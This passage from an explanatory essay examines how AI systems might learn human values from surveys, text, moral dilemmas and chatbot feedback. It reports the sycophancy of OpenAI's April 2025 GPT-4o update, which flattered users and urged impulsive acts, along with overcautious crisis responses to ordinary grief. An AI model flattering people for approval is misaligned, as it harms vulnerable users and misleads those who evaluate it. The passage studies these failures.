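The random details are mostly ordinary. The events that might define a life, such as a failed adoption or the early death of a parent, are part of the templates, and nobody varied them separately. The regression gives each template a total value, and GPT-5.4's totals were close to people's. With perfect agreement, a line through the 28 pairs of values would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.00 when the model answered directly and 1.28 when it reasoned first, and neither differed significantly from 1. The human values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's values for direct answers and 58% with reasoning.

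This is encouraging, because a template contains much of what makes a life good or bad. But a person and a model could rate a life the same overall even if one gave more weight to the failed adoption and the other to the happy marriage. To measure the adoption's weight, researchers would have to include it in some copies of the story and leave it out of others.

Every character also dies between the ages of 60 and 90, so the stories provide no direct evidence about the death of a child or of a parent aged 35. Applying the same exchange rate to those deaths would repeat the mistake of treating the extra pay for a small risk of death as the price of certain death.

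People and GPT-5.4 also gave only stated preferences. Their agreement suggests that a model can sometimes stand in for a survey, but not that either would choose the same way if the life were their own. Testing that would require experiments on real decisions. People may also focus too much on an age at death printed in a story, as Kahneman and colleagues' hypothesis predicts, and a model could copy that emphasis. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they can't yet tell whether GPT-5.4 recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. But when GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the two stories biased its choice about five times as strongly as it biased people's, and in the opposite direction.

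### Why people write about unusual events

The researchers nevertheless think writing may sometimes reveal preferences better than behaviour does, because temptation and inattention affect what people do. They mention Jane Austen's novels, online discussions of career regret and obituaries. Such texts contain many of the events that behavioural data lack, and a novelist may spend a chapter on a deathbed while leaving out routine activities such as shopping.

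Computer scientists use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times, "hugged" 610,000 and "blinked" 391,000. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

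| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the text also describes crashes from other years and countries. But the difference between cars and airplanes is far too large for those crashes to explain most of it.

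Gordon and Van Durme propose that people leave out what their readers already expect, such as the fact that a man has two legs. People also write more about things they value, even when these are unsurprising. For example, reports of a forest fire usually mention the people it killed but not the chipmunks. People also omit unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. So the amount of text about an event depends partly on how surprising it is and how much it matters.

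For a value learner, this is both an advantage and a trap. Text supplies many examples of rare and serious events, which solves the problem of having no data about them. But the number of mentions is not a measure of significance. Roughly,

mentions = number of events × average mentions per event

To estimate an event's significance from text, a learner would have to divide the number of times it is mentioned by the number of times it happened, which it could get only from other records. It would then have to separate significance from surprise. Even a million condemnations of murder would not show how bad people think murder is compared with losing a leg, for the same reason that unanimous choices could not show exactly how much weight people give an emergency. A story in which someone gives up one thing she values for another is more informative.

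Gordon and Van Durme point out that writers imply some routine facts without stating them. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and someone who complains of not having slept for days implies that people usually sleep every day. A learner could look for such hints, although they are harder to extract than direct statements.

### What people die of and what the news covers

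The causes of death in news coverage can differ greatly from what people actually die from. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. It covered 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of articles was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

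Some of these ratios are too high. In the methodology for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the search counted articles that mentioned a cause several times, even if they weren't about a death. The search terms for homicide included "assault" and "violent crime", although most assaults kill nobody. The search also counted articles about terrorism in conflicts, so the terrorism ratio compares coverage of attacks anywhere with deaths in the United States. The main result is still fairly solid, because a larger set of more than 200 American news sources gave similar shares.

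An earlier analysis by a researcher named Isch found the same pattern in 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism. A learner that used articles per death to measure significance would weight a death from terrorism about 11,600 times as heavily as one from heart disease. Even people who consider murder worse than illness would hardly consider it that much worse. Part of the difference in coverage comes from novelty. Our World in Data notes that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day.

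Readers don't necessarily absorb this imbalance. The survey by Lieder and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how often murder occurs. But the Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought* describes a study in which people did not overestimate dramatic causes of death, and deaths among people they knew affected their judgement more than the news did. A language model has no acquaintances whose deaths could offset the imbalance in the news, but it can learn from mortality statistics if its training text includes them.

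Some evidence suggests that language models partly correct for reporting bias. *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of whether models distinguish likely, unlikely and impossible events, found that they gave lower probabilities to descriptions of improbable events than to descriptions of probable ones. They would not reliably do this if they simply copied how often people write about each kind.

Models that learn from images and captions find some of the things people leave unsaid harder to learn than others. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains that they can handle a rare phrase like "yellow banana" because they see many other yellow things and many other bananas. Time is harder for them to learn because it looks different in each case, and the hour before an exam looks nothing like the hour before a game. Only 0.2% of the captions help with it, compared with 3.2% that contain the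 word "black". The death of a parent may be more like time than colour, because what it means to someone depends on her age, her family and what she and her parent last said to each other.

It is still uncertain whether reporting bias explains the high value GPT-5.4 gives to a long life. News coverage exaggerates certain causes of death, but that need not affect the dollar value a model gives to a year of life. GPT-4o mini also learned from text, and it valued length of life less than a third as much as people did. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on more and less dramatic writing and compare the trade-offs they make, but nobody has done this yet.

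## Moral emergencies: whether hypothetical choices predict real ones

Researchers who lack records of a rare choice can ask people about a hypothetical one, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with whole lives. Psychologists do the same with moral emergencies, in which someone must decide quickly who will be harmed. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered the largest collection of such choices for *The Moral Machine experiment* by asking the public what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash.

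Awad and colleagues explain that nobody can study enough real cases, because drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may not have realised they did. The researchers add that people need to agree in advance on what a car should do, however rare these dilemmas are.

### Forty million decisions about invented crashes

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a car about to have an unavoidable accident. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

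A program builds the dilemmas from 20 kinds of character, putting one to five characters in each group. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 are split evenly among six factors: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In those 12, the program also picks at random which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, an average of fewer than two per possible dilemma, so they had to average across dilemmas to estimate the weight of each factor.

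Their measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is

AMCE = P(visitors spare the young) − P(visitors spare the elderly)

averaged over all the other details. The result was 0.49. When one group is young and the other elderly, visitors must spare one of them, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time. In the logit choice model, if all the visitors were one person, this would be a weight of ln(0.745/0.255), or about 1.07.

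The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It also conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal to forbid self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by age.

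### Who answered, and what they could not say

The standard error of the age estimate is only 0.0008 because there were so many decisions, but it doesn't measure bias from who made them. Visitors chose to come to the site, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population. Reweighting can correct for recorded traits such as age and income, but only 492,921 visitors completed the survey that asked about those traits. It can't correct for whatever makes someone want to answer questions about whom a car should kill. The country results are somewhat reassuring, since countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to those from the United States.

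The format is a more serious problem, because a visitor who thinks a car should ignore age has no button for that view. The site would record an AMCE of 0.49 if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. The second group would choose based on other details, which are random, and so would spare the young about half the time. The site would also record 0.49 if every visitor leaned weakly towards the young. A value learner can't tell from the average whether most people want cars to consider age at all.

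Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, using several studies with a revised format. They concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the Moral Machine's forced choices. Their criticism applies most directly to traits such as gender, age and wealth, and largely does not affect the preference for saving more lives.

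The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Every visitor knew exactly who was on the road and who would die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. Awad told Inside Science that similar trade-offs still arise statistically, because over millions of ordinary situations a car's behaviour will lead to more deaths among cyclists or more among passengers. That is a good reason to study the trade-offs, but weights derived from choices where death was certain may not suit small risks. Someone might accept a slightly higher risk for cyclists and still refuse to run one over.

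### Letting people flip a coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* uses data from 132 people, who each considered 40 pairs of patients and decided which patient should receive the only kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. One version of the data requires a choice, while the other lets people avoid choosing by flipping a coin. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's decisions predicted the other 20 much better than language models given the same examples in their prompts. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, did almost as well.

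| Method of prediction | Forced choice | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, without examples | 54–64% | 41–52% |
| The same models, with 20 examples | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree fitted to 20 examples | 77% | 71% |
| Small neural network fitted to 20 examples | 82% | 76% |

In the forced version, the examples helped four of the language models and hurt the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, by about the same amount. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make better use of examples.

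The researchers also trained a small network on 30 choices from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in total. It predicted 77% of the remaining choices when people had to choose and 67% when they could flip a coin. Networks fitted to 20 choices from one person did better in both versions, which suggests that people weigh the same facts differently and that a short set of dilemmas can detect these differences. The comparison is rough because the two tests held back different choices. The decision tree also predicted better with personal data only when coin flips were allowed.

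Indecision was harder for language models to learn. At first they almost never flipped the coin, even when the researchers reworded the option. After training on people's decisions they flipped it more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

The study also shows that a test needs hard dilemmas to reveal how language models differ from people. The models agreed with people when every consideration favoured the same patient and over 90% of respondents made the same choice, but they often departed from the majority when the considerations conflicted.

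### One mouse or five

Predicting people's answers to the second half of a questionnaire from the first half doesn't show what they would do in an emergency. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared people's questionnaire answers with what they did. They used mice as the potential victims because human victims would have to consent, which would change the dilemma.

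First, 208 students considered ten invented dilemmas online, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the sacrifice would be. Philosophers call the sacrifice the consequentialist option because it is justified by its results. The students separately rated the deontological option, which is to refuse to harm the one person. They also answered questionnaires on traits such as empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking.

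One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 208 students, 192 completed this part. A separate group of 83 rated the ten dilemmas and then answered a written version of the mouse choice.

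| Result | Written version | Laboratory version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who did not redirect the shock | 34% | 16% |
| Change in the odds of redirecting it, per extra point for the consequentialist option | × 2.14 (p = 0.030) | × 1.35 (p = 0.406) |

In both versions, most students chose to redirect the shock, but the majority was larger in the laboratory. In the logit model, the written answers imply a weight of 0.66 on sparing the larger group, while the laboratory choices imply 1.66. A learner that relied on the written answers would therefore underestimate this weight by more than half.

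The ratings predicted the written mouse choice, but there was no clear sign that they predicted the laboratory one. None of the personality measures, including empathy for mice, predicted the laboratory choice either. The ratings did predict how students experienced it. For each extra point they gave the consequentialist option, students reported 0.6 points less doubt and 0.7 points less discomfort on seven-point scales. Among those who pressed the button, each extra point went with pressing it 1.4 seconds sooner.

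No student answered the written mouse question and then faced the real cages. The experiment therefore tested whether general ratings, mostly about human victims, predict a particular act towards animals. It didn't test whether students' answers to a closely matched question would have predicted what they did.

It is also unclear how many students believed the shocks were real. On average, they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would be delivered, although only 12 were completely certain. The researchers asked this in the debriefing, where students also learned that the shocks were fake, so hindsight may have raised the figure. Excluding those 12 students didn't change the results, and average discomfort was 5.3 out of 7. Still, a student who thinks the shock is probably fake faces less pressure than one who is sure it is real.

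### Published reanalyses

Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior*, found a statistical gap in the argument. An association can be significant in one group and not in another without the two associations differing significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant.

In the published figures, the two associations differ by ln(2.14) − ln(1.35), or 0.46, on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, with a standard error of about 0.50. The 95% interval for the laboratory group runs from about × 0.66 to × 2.7, which includes both the × 2.14 from the written version and × 1, meaning no association. The ratings may therefore predict conduct as well as they predict written answers, or not at all.

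In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the study was too small to compare the two associations, but maintain that the laboratory group alone had a 97% chance of revealing an association as strong as × 2.14. That figure looks too high, since the standard error implied by their results gives about 56%.

The two sides also disagree about Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Evans and Brandt calculated a factor of 3.47 in favour of no difference. Bostyn and Roets calculated 5.11 in favour of a positive difference, divided it by 3.47, and concluded that a positive difference is about 1.5 times as credible as none. However, their factor appears to compare a positive difference with a negative one. If so, the division is a mistake and no difference is about twice as credible as a positive one, though the evidence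 is weak either way.

Plunkett and Greene, in another commentary, subtracted each student's deontological rating from her consequentialist one. The association between this difference and the laboratory choice was marginally significant. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings vary by different amounts and that subtracting one from the other discards information. The finding is too fragile to show that the ratings predict conduct, but it is another reason not to conclude that they don't.

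The finding that people redirected the shock more often in the laboratory is better supported, though it comes from one experiment with students. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had already compared hypothetical and real choices. In one of their studies, participants' choices affected how a charity distributed extra meals to children. Bostyn and Roets reply that those children gained meals whatever participants chose, so nobody had to inflict harm.

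### What invented dilemmas can supply

Invented dilemmas are a form of curated data, and their main advantage is coverage. The Moral Machine, for example, can produce any combination of its characters on demand. Dilemmas also show how people weigh one feature of an emergency against another, and the kidney study suggests that 20 questions may be enough to measure this for one person.

Hypothetical choices are less useful for comparing emergencies with everyday concerns. Every outcome in the Moral Machine involves a death, so the answers can't show how much a life matters compared with arriving on time. Asking people to choose between a child's life and convenience wouldn't help much, because nearly everyone would give the same answer. Questions about small risks have the same insensitivity problem as the payment surveys.

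Answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't establish how someone will act when she has 20 seconds to decide and a victim in front of her. To learn that, developers would need records of real or convincingly staged emergencies, and ethics limits what they can stage.

### When statement and conduct differ

Suppose a woman says she would never harm one mouse to spare five, and then presses a button that does that. The case for judging her values by her action is that she gave up nothing by making the statement. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people might answer hypothetical dilemmas differently from how they act because they misjudge an unfamiliar situation or want to appear virtuous. In either case, her action is better evidence of what matters to her, because the mice were in front of her and she knew her choice would have consequences.

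The case for trusting her statement is that she made it calmly, whereas fear, haste or temptation may have determined the act. Bostyn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by FeldmanHall and others, in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A person who took the money might sincerely regret it, like the smoker who wants to quit. The mouse experiment also gives some support to statements, because students who had rated the consequentialist option lower felt more doubt and discomfort. Their stated views were related to how they felt about the choice, even if those views didn't decide what they did.

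Neither the woman's statement nor her conduct should always take priority, because they can differ for different reasons. If she pressed the button because seeing the mice made her realise that five shocks are worse than one, she learned something about her values, and the learner should follow her conduct. If she pressed it in a panic, the learner should follow her statement. Asking her afterwards, once she is calm and knows the facts, would help distinguish these cases, though people also find reasons to approve of what they have already done.

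The learner's task matters too. An emergency planner estimating how many bystanders will help needs to predict how people will actually behave, including when they panic. An assistant that acts on the woman's behalf has no reason to copy her panic, and should give more weight to what she endorses on reflection.

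## Mental health crises: what chatbot feedback data miss

Unlike psychologists, who have to stage emergencies to study them, chatbot developers have records of real ones. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and a small share of them are suicidal or losing touch with reality while using them. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so if those ratings give such conversations too little weight, or otherwise weight them wrongly, the chatbot may respond badly to the people most at risk.

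### How rare crises are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of different kinds of serious trouble. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, which also allows a rough estimate of the number of messages showing such signs.

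| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The groups overlap, and the first row mixes two definitions. Its share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

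A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five with signs of suicidal thoughts and one with signs of psychosis or mania. That is about as small a share as in the opening example, but the learner there had only 3 emergencies, whereas OpenAI receives millions of such messages a week.

Emotional conversations in general are more common than conversations about a crisis. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection. Their sample left out minors, people who had opted out of training, and conversations that users had deleted. If people are especially likely to delete a conversation about suicide, the sample will contain too few of them. The choice of categories also affects the 1.9% figure, since a request for tips on reducing stress counted as health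 and fitness.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It classes 2.9% as "affective", meaning people wanted interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions, so the study provides little evidence about psychosis.

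*Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), a STAT article reposted by Information for Practice, still relied on the October 2025 estimates in April 2026. It argued that the move from typing to speaking will probably make the problem worse. Anthropic notes that OpenAI found emotional topics more common in voice conversations, so shares measured when most users typed may soon be too low. A University of Michigan article reports that users asked for personal advice in about 6% of a million Claude conversations. That category includes questions about whether to take a job or move to a new city, so the figure isn't evidence of more crises.

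### Finding one conversation in a thousand

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find conversations that involve a mental health crisis. When crises are rare, even a good classifier will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis, and that a classifier flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the rest (its specificity). About 91% of the conversations it flags would not involve a crisis.

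| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 100 | 95 |
| No crisis | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

The detector raises about ten false alarms for each true case. It would raise about 105 if the prevalence were 0.01%, which is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

Simply counting the flags would put the prevalence at 1.09%, eleven times the true figure. An analyst who knows how accurate the detector is can correct for this:

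true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the analyst must know the specificity almost exactly. If she assumes 99% and it is really 99.05%, her estimate will be 0.047%, less than half the true value. If it is really 99.1%, her estimate will be slightly below zero. To measure the specificity with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, she would need nearly 40,000 hand-checked ordinary conversations.

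Published checks are much smaller. In Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations, and their labels for the type of affective conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time. 100 conversations are too few to tell whether the classifier mislabels 1% or 3% of unemotional conversations, and a 3% error rate would be enough to produce the entire 2.9%.

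OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the true cases. It doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors, so the figure of 1.2 million people could be far too high or too low.

A detector that is poor at counting crises can still help people collect examples of them. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would find a crisis in about one of every 12, compared with one in 1,000 across all conversations. They would not see the 5% of crises that the detector missed, which may well be the ones where people only hint at what they are planning.

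### How ratings train a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a language model. The model starts by imitating ideal answers from people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, the developers' reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A feedback signal can come from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, or from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked the answer, not that she preferred it to another.

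OpenAI combines signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, and their relative weights shape the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share s of the total reward, the scores are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3s
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3s

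Once s exceeds one third, training will favour the flattering answer, although the main signal still prefers the candid one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks something like this happened to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

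The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

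Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

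OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday the problems with the model's behaviour were clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

### What average approval can hide

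OpenAI established that the updated model was sycophantic and that its tests had missed this. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the new signal.

The accounts also don't report how the model responded to people in crisis. OpenAI says such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, but not how often the update harmed anyone. So the claim that high average approval concealed harm in rare conversations is an inference. The known fault was also common, since it was apparent within days of ordinary use. But if average ratings failed to reveal a common fault, they would be even less likely to reveal a rare one.

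Chatterji and colleagues report that 86% of users' feedback clicks are thumbs-up. If an update raised approval to 87% in ordinary conversations but lowered it from 86% to zero in the 0.05% that show signs of suicidal thoughts, overall approval would still rise, to 86.96%. The complete failure in crisis conversations would lower the average by only 0.04 percentage points.

A small test would include very few people in crisis. OpenAI doesn't say how many users tried the update before release, but by its later estimates, a test of 10,000 users would include about 15 with signs of suicidal planning in a given week and about 7 with signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the update went out, so at the same rate, about 350,000 of them would have shown signs of psychosis or mania that week.

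OpenAI could analyse ratings from crises separately, since there should be plenty of them. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one conversation in 10,000 over a year and found about 60,000 answers that a user had rated and then followed with another message. That implies about 600 million such ratings. If people with suicidal thoughts rate answers as often as anyone else, about 300,000 of those ratings came from them.

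But ratings given during a crisis may be misleading. Someone in a manic episode may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises his plan to spend his savings, and a thumbs-down to one that suggests calling a doctor. Counting his rating 1,000 times would train the chatbot to please him even more, assuming the extra weight kept its effect in a large network. Importance weighting can correct for how rarely people have crises, but the ratings would still measure what people approve of rather than what is good for them.

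Weak evidence suggests that approval is high where this matters. Chatterji and colleagues also used a language model to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. Satisfied messages outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one in the category that includes relationships, personal reflection, small talk and roleplay, compared with 2.7 to one for technical help. But these judgements are unreliable. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with human labels was 0.14, and people's agreement with each other was only 0.20.

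Measures of mood have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that people's messages became slightly more positive over the course of emotional conversations. In an appendix, it acknowledges that an average could hide some conversations that spiral downwards, and reports that the full distribution shows no separate group of them. But a group of one in a thousand would be hard to see in such a distribution. Anthropic also instructed the classifier to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive. A person who grew calm after deciding to kill herself would therefore appear to have improved.

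### Cases that clinicians wrote and graded

After the update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. For crises, it turned to curated data, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors who wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or advised on what counts as a good one. OpenAI used their work to train and test a version of GPT-5 that it released on 3 October 2025.

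Clinicians graded 1,814 answers to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models did the grading in its benchmarks. The automated tests and the estimates for real traffic both compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

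| Area | Fall in bad answers, real traffic | Fall in bad answers, clinicians' grades | Acceptable answers, automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% |

In the first row, the automated tests imply that bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. Part of the gap may come from the different baselines, since GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August model did. The choice of test cases may explain more. OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. This makes the tests demanding but favours the new model, because they probably leave out conversations that only the new model handles badly.

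The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the answers. How good that is depends on how many answers they judged acceptable. Two clinicians who each marked half the answers acceptable at random would agree 50% of the time, but if they each marked 80% acceptable, they would agree 68% of the time, which is close to 71%. An automated score of 92% therefore means that the model usually followed OpenAI's guidelines on questions where experts quite often disagree about the right answer.

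Anthropic's tests suggest that single messages are too easy a test of how models handle a crisis. When a message showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, the company's late-2025 models responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In simulated conversations with several exchanges, Anthropic reports rates of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. It also had the models take over real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which earlier versions had handled poorly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

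A warning sign can also come from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about past signs of danger that the model can consult for a limited time. OpenAI says its updates improved safe responses across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them presumably misreport what a person said.

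OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests on their own products. OpenAI calls its clinicians independent, but they belong to a network it created. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of the tool it uses to test for sycophancy, which lets outsiders make their own comparisons. The tests measure only what the chatbot writes, not whether anyone called a helpline or was safer a week later.

### The cost of false alarms

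A chatbot can also treat ordinary sadness as an emergency. Someone who writes that she misses her late mother may want to talk about her, and a list of crisis numbers could make her feel that she has said something wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switched individual emotional messages to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledging "strong reactions" from users. This shows that some people objected, but not how many or whether the switch was unnecessary for them.

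Anthropic reports that its models almost never refuse harmless requests related to suicide, such as questions about prevention research. The refusal rate was 0.075% for Opus 4.5 and zero for Haiku 4.5. That is reassuring for researchers, but the rate doesn't count other overreactions, such as giving a grieving person a helpline number instead of a conversation.

The trade-off is clearer in another of Anthropic's tests, in which models had to continue older conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could seem excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus. Anthropic had not limited the test to conversations that needed correcting, so the low figures are not as bad as they look.

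OpenAI checked the safety summaries for side effects by asking whether users preferred everyday answers with or without them, and found no meaningful difference. That is a reasonable test for a problem that would affect everyone, but it would not detect a serious problem for a few people, such as a writer whose chatbot keeps treating her as a danger to others because of her novel's plot.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the chatbot does when it suspects a crisis. Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is in one, B the benefit of responding if she is, and C the cost of responding if she isn't. Responding is worthwhile if

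p × B > (1 − p) × C

With the detector in the example, p is about 8.7%, so the benefit must be at least 10.5 times the harm. A banner with a helpline number probably meets that threshold easily, because people can ignore it. Anthropic shows such a banner even when the conversation is about a fictional suicide. Ending the conversation or alerting the police would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

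B and C are judgements of significance, and ordinary ratings are a poor source for them. The ten people who didn't need help may click thumbs-down because the response annoyed them, while the one who did need it may close the chat and call a friend without rating anything. A developer who used ratings to decide how readily the chatbot should respond would probably make it too reluctant.
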